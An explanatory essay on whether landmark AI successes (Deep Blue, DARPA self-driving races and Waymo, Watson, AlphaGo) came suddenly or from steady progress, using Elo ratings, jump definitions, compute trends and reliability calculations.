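# Gradual progress and sudden success in AI history: Deep Blue, self-driving cars, Watson and AlphaGo compared

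## The four events and how progress is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for tasks that seem to need human intelligence. Four of its best-known successes are Deep Blue's victory over the world chess champion, the self-driving car, Watson's win on a television quiz show, and AlphaGo's victories at the board game Go. People often describe each as decades of stagnation followed by sudden success.

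### The four events

In May 1997 Deep Blue, a computer IBM had built to beat the world chess champion, defeated Garry Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½ in a six-game match in New York (a win counts one point, a draw half a point). *Deep Blue*, IBM's history of the machine, calls the match an "inflection point in computing", since no computer had beaten a reigning champion in a match under standard tournament time controls before. Kasparov had won their first match 4–2 fifteen months earlier, and his rating was at an all-time high of 2820 going into the rematch, according to a contemporary account, *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*. Many people saw the rematch as a symbolic test of whether computers were catching up with human intelligence, and Kasparov admitted afterwards that the machine was "far stronger than anybody expected".

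The self-driving car had its public breakthrough in desert races, but no final match has settled when it succeeded, or whether it has yet. On 13 March 2004 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could get from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada. None of the 15 finalists finished, according to DARPA's *Grand Challenge*. The best covered 7.5 miles before getting stuck on a rock, R&D World recounts. In October 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's car won $2 million with a time of 6 hours and 53 minutes. DARPA (2014) quotes an officer who credits the first race with the "spark" for the advances that followed. By September 2026 Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had opened its service in 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service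 to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). That month it gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, according to state data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Two months later the state barred its cars from freeways, as *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) describes.

After Deep Blue, IBM's next public contest was on the American quiz show Jeopardy!, where contestants race to respond to clues on almost any subject and lose money for wrong answers. IBM's system, Watson, completed its win over two former champions on 14 January 2011, after what its project leader, Ferrucci (2013), describes as almost four years of intensive work. The match aired in February, and Watson finished with $77,147, Ken Jennings with $24,000 and Brad Rutter with $21,600. PBS (2011) recalled that sceptics had played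 down Deep Blue's win because chess comes down to complex mathematics. That objection was harder to raise against a machine that handled clues in everyday English. IBM's own history, *Watson, 'Jeopardy!' champion*, describes "a big leap" in natural language processing (the handling of human language by computers). National Geographic's *Watson Wins Jeopardy!* (2011) gives another reason for excitement, which is that Watson, unlike most earlier AI projects, did not depend mainly on a single technique. This fits poorly with the view that one new idea lies behind each success.

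Go, in which two players surround territory with black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, had long been considered the hardest classic game for computers. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 behind closed doors. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) made the result public in January 2016. No program had beaten a professional on the full-sized board without a handicap before, and the paper describes this as a feat "previously thought to be at least a decade away". AlphaGo's better-known matches came later, with a 4–1 win against Lee Sedol in March 2016 and a 3–0 win against Ke Jie in 2017, according to a University of Alberta timeline. Lee, the winner of 18 international titles, had at first predicted a landslide win for himself, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo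 versus Lee Sedol*.

### Three claims, and the difference between a milestone and a measure

In the usual account of such cases, progress was flat before the success, the success came suddenly, and a new idea caused it. Each of these three claims can be true without the others. A laboratory that buys a hundred times more hardware may succeed suddenly without a new idea, and a good idea may take ten years to produce results.

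To test the claims, we need to distinguish milestones from measures. A milestone is a publicly recognised event, such as beating a champion, while a measure is a quantity that researchers can follow before and after the event, such as a rating or the share of questions a system gets right. A Jeopardy! player can double or lose everything on a few special clues, so the final sums are a poor measure of who answers questions better. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) adds that one or two games are too few to be statistically meaningful. Watson's developers instead followed "percent answered", the share of clues that the system chooses to answer, and "precision", the share of those answers that are right. Both are needed because a cautious system can raise its precision by answering less. If a system knew the answer to 40% of all clues and could tell perfectly which ones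 it knew, it could answer half of all clues with 80% precision. If it had no idea which ones it knew, its precision would stay at 40% however few it answered. Human winners of past games set a high standard, typically getting to answer 40 to 50% of the clues and getting 85 to 95% of those right. In his record run of 74 wins, Jennings averaged 62% answered and 92% precision.

### Elo ratings

For chess and Go the standard measure is the Elo rating, a number that rises when a player does better than expected and falls when the player does worse. The difference between two ratings gives the expected score of player A against player B:

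E = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Here R_A and R_B are the two ratings, and E is A's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a point. Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91, or odds of ten to one. The formula is also used for other games; FESA's *Elo System* applies it to shogi, or Japanese chess. Only differences between ratings matter, and they are meaningful only among players who have played each other or have opponents in common. A rating of 2500 on a list of programs that play each other therefore doesn't necessarily indicate the same strength as a human grandmaster's 2500.

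The formula can also convert a match result into a rating difference, which shows how little a single match can reveal about a player's strength. Deep Blue's 3½ points out of six correspond to a lead of about 58 rating points over Kasparov. If the same machine had lost the last game instead of winning it, the calculation would have put it about 58 points behind, and few people would now speak of an inflection point. Deep Blue's loss in the 1996 match was also less of a failure than it looked. Murray Campbell, one of its developers, told Scientific American that the one game it won was "very important to us" as a sign that the team was on the right track.

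### Grades and stones in Go

Go players use an older scale. Learners start at around 30 kyu and work down to 1 kyu, after which strong amateurs rise from 1 dan to 7 dan. Professionals have their own grades, from 1 to 9 dan. The weaker player may place extra stones on the board before the game begins, and each of these handicap stones makes up for a gap of roughly one amateur grade. Professional grades are closer together, at about a third of a stone each.

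Handicaps make it possible to grade a Go program that is far too weak to play a strong human on equal terms. At the end of 1997, three trainee professionals each gave Handtalk, then the world's best program, 11 stones. Two lost and one won. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, from computer-go.info, counts the trainees as amateur 6 dan. Giving away 11 stones brings a 6 dan player down to about 6 kyu, so this was roughly Handtalk's level. The method assumes that a stone is worth the same at every level and that grades from different countries agree, which they do only approximately.

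Grades are harder to convert into Elo points. The European Go Federation (EGF) spaces its amateur grades 100 points apart, with 1 dan at 2100, but these are not ordinary Elo points, because the same gap gives a different chance of winning at different levels. By the EGF's formula, a 19 kyu player beats a 20 kyu player in about 56% of games, a 2 dan beats a 1 dan in 65%, and a 7 dan beats a 6 dan in 75%, because stronger players waste less of an advantage. In ordinary Elo terms, the three gaps are about 39, 106 and 187 points. Silver and colleagues, who used the grades of an online Go server, equated one amateur dan with 230 Elo points. Whether progress in Go looks steady therefore depends in part on the scale. A program that climbs exactly one grade a year will show a straight line on a chart in stones but an accelerating curve on a chart in Elo.

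### Plateaus, jumps and years ahead of trend

A plateau is a period in which a stated measure of performance hardly improves. Stating the measure is important because, judged by matches won against the world champion, every game program was on a plateau until its first win.

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives a useful definition of sudden progress. It is the work of AI Impacts, a research group that looked for sudden advances in the history of technology to judge how likely they are in AI. A jump, or discontinuity, is progress far above what the earlier trend predicts, and its size is the number of years by which the progress came early. Suppose the best program for some game has a rating of 2000 in 2001 and gains 50 points a year, reaching 2150 in 2004. In 2005 a new program appears with a rating of 2700. The gain of 550 points equals 11 years of progress at the earlier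 rate, but only one year has passed, so the jump is 10 years. AI Impacts counts jumps of 10 to 100 years as moderate and larger ones as large. It calls a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point falls outside any plausible continuation of it.

The size of a jump under this definition depends heavily on the earlier rate of progress. If the old programs had gained 100 points a year, the same 550-point advance would be a jump of four and a half years; at 5 points a year, it would be a jump of 109 years. Anyone who overstates the stagnation before a success therefore also overstates its suddenness. The calculation breaks down when there was no earlier progress at all. In a second study, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts sets aside such cases, such as the first scooter of a new brand, which represents infinitely many years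 of progress in the number of those scooters. The calculation also fails for the desert races, where the number of vehicles to finish went from none in 2004 to five in 2005, because a single earlier race doesn't give a rate of progress.

A jump is also different from a surprise, because a regular trend can surprise people who were not following it. People thought a professional-level Go program was a decade away, which is evidence about their expectations rather than about whether progress jumped.

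### How steady progress can look sudden

A program that gains 50 Elo points every year never makes a jump by the definition above. If draws are ignored, it must win at least four games to win a six-game match against a champion whose strength never changes. Its chance of doing so is 15p⁴(1−p)² + 6p⁵(1−p) + p⁶, where p is its chance of winning a single game, calculated from the Elo formula.

| Year | Rating relative to the champion | Chance of winning one game | Chance of winning at least four of six |
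|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −400 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 4 | −200 | 24% | 3% |
| 6 | −100 | 36% | 13% |
| 8 | level | 50% | 34% |
| 10 | +100 | 64% | 63% |
| 12 | +200 | 76% | 85% |

The first four years of work bring almost nothing that a spectator would notice. The next eight, at the same pace, take the program from almost no chance of winning to a likely victory. Someone who reads only the match results will see a long stagnation and then a breakthrough. The example shows only that steady progress can produce such results. Data are needed to determine whether progress was steady in the four real cases.

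### Computing power and better methods

The claim that a new idea caused the success raises a different difficulty, since performance can improve for several reasons at once. Compute is the amount of calculation that a system uses. Training compute goes into building the system before anyone uses it, for instance by letting it play millions of games against itself, while playing compute is what the system spends as it chooses a move or an answer. Algorithmic progress is an improvement in methods that gives more performance from the same compute. (AI Impacts also counts the calculation that researchers spend on searching for new designs.)

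AlphaGo illustrates all of these. Silver and colleagues ran it on one machine with 48 ordinary processors and 8 graphics chips, and also on a network of machines with 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips. The larger version won 77% of its games against the smaller one, a lead of about 210 Elo points that came from using more compute during play. AlphaGo also used a neural network to estimate who was winning, which was nearly as accurate as playing out many games from the same position and took 15,000 times less computation. This saving depended on a large amount of training compute as well as a better algorithm, because the network had first learned from 30 million positions, each from a separate game the program played against itself.

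Comparisons between programs often mix these causes. The Go record at computer-go.info includes a November 2014 event in which the programs ran on two-core laptops. The same graph shows AlphaGo eleven months later, running on 1,202 processors. Faster hardware alone can also produce the steady line of the invented example. In a survey of performance trends, the blogger srconstantin noted that AlphaGo's Elo rating rose only roughly linearly as its hardware grew exponentially.

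Evidence on the four cases comes from the projects' engineering records, long series of ratings and test scores, and regressions and controlled tests that separate the effects of computing power from those of algorithms. Accounts of spending and staffing show how much effort went into each project, and forecasts made before the events show what people expected.

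## The engineering record of Deep Blue, 1985 to 1997

Deep Blue was the last in a line of chess machines that Feng-hsiung Hsu started as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University in June 1985. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005), he recalled seeing Belle, a Bell Laboratories machine that played at the level of a national master, and wondering what would happen if such a machine ran a thousand times faster. He and a few colleagues worked on the machines for the next twelve years, first at the university and from 1989 at IBM. They kept to one basic design, so their records can be used to compare speed and results from one machine to the next.

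### From ChipTest to Deep Blue

Hsu began by fitting a move generator, the circuit that works out the possible moves in a position, onto a single chip. He and fellow students built a machine around it, ChipTest, and entered it in the 1986 North American championship for chess computers after seven weeks' work. Its search hardware ignored castling and repeated positions, and the machine finished with only an even score. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) reports that in 1987 ChipTest examined 400,000 to 500,000 positions per second, about four times as many as the leading machines of 1986, and won every game of the championship.

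Its successor, Deep Thought, defeated Bent Larsen at a tournament in Long Beach, California, in November 1988, becoming the first computer to beat a grandmaster in a regular tournament game. Grandmaster is the highest title in chess, and Larsen had once been a contender for the world championship. In 1989 Deep Thought also won the world computer championship with five points out of five, as ICGA's *Deep Thought (Chess)* records. That October it lost two exhibition games to Kasparov in New York. The team had expected to lose but still found the machine's play "rather disappointing".

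IBM's team completed an interim machine, Deep Thought 2, in 1991. It could run up to 24 chess processors at once, while Deep Thought had usually run two. Results were uneven. A list in Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* includes a score of only 2½ out of 7 at Hannover in 1991, but in 1993 the machine beat the Danish national team 3–1. By 1995 it played at close to 2600 on the international rating scale, about 200 points below Kasparov, according to *Deep Blue System Overview* (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995).

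The first Deep Blue followed in 1996, with 216 copies of a new chip that had taken more than three years to design. Unlike the old chip, which only generated moves, the new one was a complete chess machine. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu's *Deep Blue* (2002), the project's main technical paper, gives the speeds of both versions.

| Machine | Positions per second | Estimated strength | Notable results |
|---|---|---|---|
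| ChipTest (1986–87) | 400,000–500,000 | – | North American computer champion, 1987 |
| Deep Thought (1988–91) | 700,000–750,000; over 2 million with six processors | 2552 on the US scale | Beat Larsen, 1988; lost 0–2 to Kasparov, 1989 |
| Deep Thought 2 (1991–95) | 3–5 million | Close to 2600 on the international scale | Beat the Danish team 3–1, 1993; 3½ out of 5 at the world computer championship, 1995 |
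| Deep Blue, first version (1996) | 50–100 million | 120 points below Kasparov, from six games | Lost 2–4 to Kasparov |
| Deep Blue, upgraded (1997) | 126 million on average in the match | About 2875, from six games | Beat Kasparov 3½–2½ |

The ratings are hard to compare over time because they come from two different scales and, for Deep Blue, from very few games. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, warned against taking the figure of 2875 too seriously for this reason. The speeds are more reliable, but the 200 million positions per second that popular accounts usually give for the 1997 machine is close to its speed only in quiet positions. In sharp positions it slowed to about 100 million.

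Search speed stayed at 3 to 5 million positions per second from 1991 to 1995, while Hsu designed the new chip, and then rose at least tenfold within a year. Deep Thought 2 still improved in those four years, from the level of an average grandmaster to nearly that of an elite one. Some of its processors failed and the team did not replace them, so the improvement must have come mainly from better software.

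### How Deep Blue chose a move

A chess program examines its own possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies, and so on. A ply is one move by one player. Since no computer can follow every line to the end of the game, the program stops at some depth and scores the positions there, giving higher scores to those that look better for it. It then works backwards by the minimax rule, choosing the highest score on its own turns and assuming that the opponent will choose the lowest on theirs.

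Suppose that the program can choose between three moves, and that the opponent has three replies to each.

| Program's move | Values after the three replies | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 5, 4 | 3 |
| B | 2, 7, 8 | 2 |
| C | 6, 1, 9 | 1 |

The program should play A, which guarantees it a 3. Alpha-beta pruning finds the same move by evaluating six positions instead of nine. The program first examines all three replies to A and establishes that it can get at least 3. The first reply to B leads to a 2, so the opponent can hold B to 2 or less, and the program can drop B without looking at the other replies. The first reply to C doesn't rule it out, but the second leads to a 1, so the program can drop C too.

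The saving depends on the order of the moves. If the program had examined C first, then B, then A, it would have had to evaluate all nine positions. Deep Blue's chips therefore generated the most promising moves first, beginning with captures of valuable pieces by less valuable ones.

Pruning greatly reduces the search in chess because it applies at every level of the tree. According to Hsu and colleagues, each extra ply multiplies the number of positions by about 38 under plain minimax but only by about six with pruning. At 38 per ply, a 12-ply search would cover about 9 × 10¹⁸ positions and take more than 1,400 years at 200 million positions per second. Deep Blue reached an average depth of about 12 plies in three minutes.

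Stopping every line at the same depth causes mistakes. If the last ply is the capture of a knight, the program may count the knight as won even though the opponent can recapture on the next move. Deep Blue, like most programs, therefore followed sequences of captures until the position was quiet. It also used selective extensions, which search some lines much further than others. ChipTest had begun doing this in 1987 by looking deeper wherever a player had only one good reply. In Deep Blue's more elaborate version, a line earned credit for each forcing move, and the program used the credit to search the line deeper. In the 1997 match it followed some lines for about 40 plies. The extensions reduced the ordinary search depth by about two plies.

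The chips contained the evaluation function, which scores each position. It covered thousands of features, such as king safety and pawn arrangement. In ordinary software, every added feature slows the program down, so a better evaluation can lead to weaker play. Deep Blue's circuits largely avoided this problem by computing many features at the same time. A fast part added up the large and simple terms, such as the values of the pieces, in a single clock cycle. A slower part scanned the board column by column, but only about 15% of positions needed it. Hsu estimated that an ordinary computer would have needed up to 40,000 instructions to do a chip's work on one position. The drawback was that new features generally required a new chip, although the team could change the weight of each feature in software.

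The 1997 machine had 30 general-purpose processors, each controlling 16 chess chips, for a total of 480 chips. In a 12-ply search, one processor examined the first four plies, all 30 shared the next four, and the chips searched the last four. Each stage multiplied the number of positions by about a thousand, so the chips handled more than 99% of them. The chips could in theory examine about a billion positions per second, but for most positions the system sustained at most a fifth of that, because it is hard to keep so many chips usefully busy.

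Deep Blue began games from an opening book, a prepared collection of good opening moves. The 1995 version drew on a database of 300,000 games and kept only moves that were played often and had good results. When the book had no move for a position, a second system, the "extended book", helped the machine find a reasonable one.

### Two hundred points for each tenfold increase in speed

The team planned its hardware with a simple rule, which Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, quote from a paper of 1995: a tenfold increase in speed adds 200 Elo points. As a formula,

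gain in Elo = 200 × log₁₀(new speed / old speed)

The 200-point rule comes from experiments in which Belle played against itself at different search depths. Each extra ply added about 200 points. An extra ply takes about six times the speed, so a tenfold increase in speed would add about 257 points, which makes the rule cautious. Belle had gained less from each extra ply beyond a depth of eight, which might have ruled out the plan, but Hsu and colleagues reported in 1995 that faster machines had not shown this effect. Thompson and colleagues later found a similar figure, 242 points, in the record of chess programs from 1957 to 2019.

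Deep Thought searched 700,000 positions per second, and Deep Blue averaged 126 million. By the rule, this 180-fold increase should have added about 450 rating points. Deep Thought had been roughly 350 points weaker than Kasparov in 1989. If Kasparov's strength stayed the same, Deep Blue should have been about 100 points ahead of him in 1997 and scored 3.8 out of six, compared with the 3.5 it actually scored.

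This close fit depends somewhat on the starting point. The Deep Thought that lost to Kasparov was an experimental six-processor version that could examine more than 2 million positions per second. From that speed, the increase is only about 63-fold and the predicted gain is 360 points, which would have made the 1997 match almost exactly even. On either calculation, the known rate at which ratings rose with speed was enough to bring the machine to Kasparov's level, so no sudden leap is needed to explain the result.

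The team had made much the same calculation in advance. The team added 200 points to Kasparov's lead because he had studied Deep Thought's games, and concluded that the machine needed to search three more plies, or at least 150 million positions per second. The 1997 machine ran slightly below that speed, but it had an advantage the calculation left out. It had never played a public game, so Kasparov could not study it as he had studied Deep Thought.

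### What changed between the matches

The rule explains much less of the difference between 1996 and 1997. The second Deep Blue was between 1.3 and 2.5 times as fast as the first, depending on which speed is used for the first. By the rule, that is worth 20 to 80 points, but the match results imply a gain of almost 180. Campbell and colleagues, who built Deep Blue, write that they considered its search good enough after the first match and spent the "vast majority" of their time on the evaluation function. A popular account by the American Physical Society (APS), however, calls speed the biggest improvement.

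Their reason was how Kasparov had won in 1996. The score was level after four games, but by then he had found the machine's weaknesses, and he won the last two easily. Hsu's slides, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, describe the same problem in Deep Thought, which played at grandmaster level in tournaments but not in matches. A strong player can repeat whatever worked against the machine in a match, but plays it only once in a tournament.

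For the rematch the team redesigned the chip, which now recognised over 8,000 features instead of about 6,400. They added many of the new features in response to specific errors in the 1996 games or in test games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. Benjamin played the machine daily and took back moves until he found where it went wrong. Chess books recommend putting rooks on an open file, a column of the board without pawns, but Benjamin pointed out that it can be better to line them up on a file that is still closed and choose the best moment to open it. The team added a bonus for this, and Hsu believes it had a large effect in the second game of the rematch, in which Kasparov was on the defensive throughout and lost.

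Another change mattered in the sixth and last game. Kasparov chose an opening in which Deep Blue had to give up a knight for a pawn to get an attack on his king. Other programs of the time scored such attacks too low, so they took a pawn back at the first opportunity and lost the attack and then the game. The 1997 Deep Blue scored the attack higher than the lost material and won quickly. In Hsu's opinion, the 1996 version would have lost from the same position. But the team also introduced a flaw just before the match, when it raised the weights for king safety so far that the machine could no longer distinguish a very bad king position from an extremely bad one.

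In early 1997 a hardware fault slowed a single new chip to about the speed of the best commercial programs on a PC, but it still won all ten games against two of them. This suggests that the design was better as well as faster, although Hsu cautions that the chip won by repeatedly exploiting the same few weaknesses. That makes the result a poor guide to its strength against people.

### A long climb and a narrow win

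This record shows years of progress rather than long stagnation. Deep Thought was beating grandmasters nine years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and the team estimated that its machine trailed him by about 350 rating points in 1989 and 200 in 1995. Progress seems to have accelerated at the end. The gap closed by about 25 points a year until 1995, but the 1997 match result implies a gain of about 258 points in two years. Taken literally, that put Deep Blue about eight years ahead of the earlier trend, and the jump roughly coincided with the arrival of the new chip. But the calculation rests on two rough estimates and a single short match.

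Deep Blue won the 1997 match by the smallest possible margin. Hsu acknowledges that Kasparov could have drawn the second game, which would have made the final score 3–3. An outside analysis by Regan gives no sign that the upgraded machine played better chess than the first. Regan compared the players' moves in both matches with the choices of Rybka 3, a much stronger later program, and rated the 1996 machine at 2915, give or take 200 points, and the 1997 machine at 2850, give or take 190. Kasparov's moves rated only about 2600 in both matches, again with wide margins of error. Kasparov clearly won the first match despite his lower rating, so the method must miss something important. Regan notes that it measures accuracy more than the difficulty of the problems a player sets the opponent.

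The team's papers don't contain enough evidence to determine whether added knowledge, added speed or luck decided the rematch. All three could have differed from the year before, and the full 1997 machine played only six games, all against Kasparov. The papers also cover only one project, which succeeded, so broader records, such as the Swedish ratings of chess programs, are needed to determine whether the whole field was improving at this pace. The team's success also doesn't prove that a win required so much hardware. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a modern program could have matched Kasparov on a PC from 1994.

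## The engineering record of self-driving cars, from the 1980s to 2026

Beating Kasparov completed the Deep Blue project, but no single event has done the same for self-driving cars. Depending on the task, their success could be dated to 1995, when a minivan steered itself across most of America, to 2005, when five vehicles finished a desert race, or to 2020, when the public in Phoenix could first ride in taxis without drivers.

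### Highway drives before the races

In 1977, Ernst Dickmanns, an engineer at the University of the Bundeswehr in Munich, began working on computer vision for vehicles. In *Contributions to Visual Autonomous Driving* (2015), he credits the breakthrough to what he calls the 4-D approach. The computer kept a running model of how the road and other objects moved through space and time, and used each camera image to correct the model instead of interpreting each one from scratch. Cooperation with the carmaker Daimler-Benz led to a part in Prometheus, a European research programme, and to demonstrations in public traffic on a motorway near Paris in 1994.

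In November 1995 his car VaMP, a converted Mercedes, drove from Munich to Odense in Denmark. It controlled steering and speed for more than 1,600 km, according to *Long distance drive VaMP 1995*. It reached 180 km/h on a quiet stretch of motorway, while a safety driver, who sat ready to take over, watched for distant obstacles. The car made more than 400 lane changes, but the safety driver had to trigger each one because it had no rear vision. The longest stretch without interruption was about 160 km.

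Four months earlier, two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University had crossed the United States in a minivan, Navlab 5. The van steered itself for 2,800 of the 2,850 miles from Pittsburgh to San Diego, or 98%, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015). The researchers worked the throttle and brake themselves, according to Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5*. The van's steering program found the centre of the lane from lane markings, ruts, road edges or the car ahead. It sometimes failed on fresh asphalt without markings, in low sun or in shadows.

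In 2015 a car from the supplier Delphi drove itself for 99% of a 3,400-mile trip across the country in the other direction. That was only one percentage point more than in 1995, but the two figures are a poor measure of progress over those twenty years. The 98% of 1995 covered steering alone, and a share of miles gives a hard junction no more weight than an empty highway.

Research continued after 1995. *The 1997 Automated Highway Free Agent Demonstration* (Thorpe, Jochem and Pomerleau, 1997) describes a highway demonstration with two fully automated cars and two fully automated city buses. But Roos recounts that Daimler later lost interest and cut Dickmanns's funding. In *Vision for ground vehicles*, Dickmanns attributed the pace of progress to microprocessors, whose performance was rising about tenfold every four to five years. At that rate, a 2005 processor would have been 100 to 300 times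 as fast as a 1995 one.

### What changed between the 2004 and 2005 races

The DARPA races allowed no human help once a vehicle had started. The best vehicle in 2004 covered 7.3 miles of the 142-mile course, according to Sebastian Thrun's *Winning the DARPA Grand Challenge*. Thrun led the Stanford team that won the next race, and *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006), the team's paper on the winning car, explains much of the difference between the two results.

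The race was easier than ordinary driving in some ways. Two hours before the start, each team received a list of 2,935 points that marked the course, with the width of the corridor and the speed limit at each, so the vehicles didn't have to plan a route. When one vehicle caught up with another, officials stopped the slower one. DARPA had told the teams that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup truck could physically manage the course. The Stanford team concluded that the problem was software and started with a standard Volkswagen.

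Five lasers on Stanley's roof measured the height of the ground ahead. The simplest version of the software marked an obstacle wherever two nearby points differed in height by more than a threshold, such as 15 cm. But the lasers scanned the same patch at different moments, and the car pitched and rolled in between. At 30 metres, an error of half a degree in the car's estimated tilt shifts a point by about 26 cm, enough for the software to mark flat road as an obstacle. In the team's test data, the simple rule misclassified 12.6% of the drivable ground.

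Thrun and colleagues found that these errors grew with the time between two readings. Their improved rule marks an obstacle only if

P(|Z₁ − Z₂| > δ) > α

Here Z₁ and Z₂ are the two heights, δ is the height threshold and α is the probability the rule requires. In the calculation, the height difference becomes more uncertain as the time between the readings increases.

Stanley learned good values for δ, α and the error model from human driving. A person drove over clear ground, and a program labelled the car's track as drivable and a strip on either side as obstacles. It then adjusted the values until they separated the two as well as possible. On new data, false obstacles fell from 12.6% of drivable ground to 0.002%. The share of the side strips marked as obstacles hardly changed, at about 22%, so the car had not simply become blind to obstacles. (Most of the ground in those strips was in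 fact flat.)

Combining lasers with a camera let Stanley drive faster. The lasers could reliably detect obstacles only up to about 22 metres away, enough for safe driving at up to 25 miles per hour, but the team thought Stanley would need to reach 35. The camera could see beyond 70 metres, but its images alone didn't show which ground was road. Stanley therefore used the camera image to learn the colours of a patch of ground that the lasers had found to be clear, then looked for the same colours farther ahead. It could adapt to a new surface in under a second. Because the camera system sometimes misclassified drivable grass as an obstacle, it influenced only the speed, not the steering. The team estimated that without the camera Stanley would have finished in about 7 hours and 5 minutes. Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm took 7:04:50, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Five robots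 finish DARPA racecourse* (2005), so Stanley may have needed the camera to win.

The third change was testing. The team had a complete working car nearly a year before the race, and tracked the average distance between failures that forced a human to take over, which rose from about 1 mile in December 2004 to 20 miles in July 2005. The car drove the last 418 miles before the qualifying event without a failure. Even so, Stanley's laser data stalled 17 times during the race, and the car swerved noticeably four times to avoid obstacles that did not exist.

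### Whether the 2005 result was a jump

Stanley's chance of finishing the 132-mile course can be estimated from its test record. If failures occur at random and a vehicle averages m miles between them, its probability of finishing is e^(−132/m).

| Average distance between failures | Chance of finishing 132 miles |
|---|---|
| 1 mile (Stanley, December 2004) | practically zero |
| 20 miles (Stanley, July 2005) | 0.1% |
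| 50 miles | 7% |
| 100 miles | 27% |
| 200 miles | 52% |
| 400 miles | 72% |

A car that improves from 1 mile between failures to 20 is twenty times as reliable but still has almost no chance of finishing. Another tenfold improvement makes it more likely than not to finish. As with the chess match, the public result can change abruptly while the underlying measure improves continuously.

Reliability improved very quickly, though. If all the vehicles in each DARPA Grand Challenge had been equally reliable, the best distance of 7.3 miles among 15 starters in 2004 would suggest a failure about every 2 miles, and five finishers among 23 starters in 2005 would suggest one about every 86 miles. That is a roughly fortyfold gain in 19 months. The estimate is crude because the vehicles were not equally good and the two courses differed.

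There is no earlier rate to compare the fortyfold gain with, but part of it was the ordinary progress of beginners. Stanford built its car from nothing in this period, and the number of registered teams rose from 107 to 195. A photograph published by R&D World shows Sandstorm at the 2004 qualifying round. It finished second in 2005, so even a vehicle from the failed race could finish the next one after more work.

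The paper on Stanley gives little evidence of a single breakthrough. Thrun and colleagues write that the overall design followed common practice, and they credit machine learning and extensive testing. The race software ran on three computers with laptop processors. Five vehicles finished, the first three within about 20 minutes of each other, which would be surprising if success had depended on one team's secret. The race shows that reliability improved rapidly on one kind of terrain, but it is weak evidence of a sudden jump in driving technology as a whole.

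Stanley couldn't drive in traffic, and its software couldn't tell tall grass from rocks. DARPA's third race, the Urban Challenge of 2007, added other traffic and required vehicles to choose their own routes through a course of streets. Carnegie Mellon's Boss won it. In 2009 Google started the self-driving car project that later became Waymo, and in 2020 the project opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by IIHS, an American research institute funded by insurers. The Phoenix service opened fifteen years after Stanley's win.

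### Why a good demonstration was so far from a service

In a discussion of AI forecasting with Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, compared the language model GPT-3 to a self-driving car that does well in 99% of road situations, and called such a car "economically almost worthless".

Suppose a car meets one situation per mile that it could get wrong, and one mistake in a hundred causes an injury. Both numbers are invented, and they matter less than the pattern.

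| Situations handled correctly | Miles between mistakes | Miles between injury crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 99.99% | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 99.999% | 100,000 | 10 million |

According to Waymo's safety data, human drivers have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or one every 265,000 miles, on comparable streets in the cities Waymo serves. The 99% car in the example would injure people about 26 times as often. To match human drivers, it would have to handle 99.96% of situations correctly. Most of the work is therefore in the last percentage point, where each further improvement requires the car to handle rarer events.

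Demonstrations reveal almost nothing about this last stage, because a spectator could hardly distinguish a car that makes a mistake every 10,000 miles on average from one ten times as reliable. The less reliable car has a 99% chance of completing Stanley's course without a mistake, and a 75% chance on a trip as long as Navlab 5's.

Serious crashes are so rare that developers need millions of miles of driving to show that a car is safer than a human driver. Human drivers have a crash with serious or fatal injuries about once every 4.8 million miles on the same streets. To show with 95% confidence that a car does better, its developers would need about 14 million miles without a single such crash. (If an event doesn't occur in N miles, its true rate per mile is probably below 3/N.) One test car that drives 100,000 miles a year would need 143 years, and a fleet of 100 would need 17 months. Stanley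 had driven little more than 1,200 autonomous miles when its development ended. Simulation and the study of minor incidents can shorten the process, but old miles can become less informative when the software changes.

### Disengagement reports

While the cars still had safety drivers, the best-known public measure of progress came from California, which required companies to report disengagements, the times during testing when the automation failed or the safety driver took over for safety. Journalists and companies often used the reports to rank companies by miles per disengagement.

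Stanford had used nearly the same measure for Stanley, and it worked well there because one team applied one definition on similar terrain. These conditions no longer hold in comparisons between companies or over many years. Suppose a company tests only in quiet suburbs, where its car has one disengagement every 10,000 miles, but the car would have one every 1,000 miles in a city centre. The company then makes the car twice as reliable in both places and moves half its testing to the centre. Even though the car has improved, its published figure falls from 10,000 miles per disengagement to about 3,600.

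A company can also improve its figure by telling safety drivers to wait longer before they take over, which makes testing more dangerous. Many takeovers are precautions that would not have ended in a crash, and the reports don't show how many. The measure no longer applies once the safety driver leaves the car, and removing the driver is the step that matters most for a taxi service. Disengagements help developers find faults, and a falling rate on fixed routes is real evidence of progress, but the figures are poor evidence for ranking companies or judging long-term trends.

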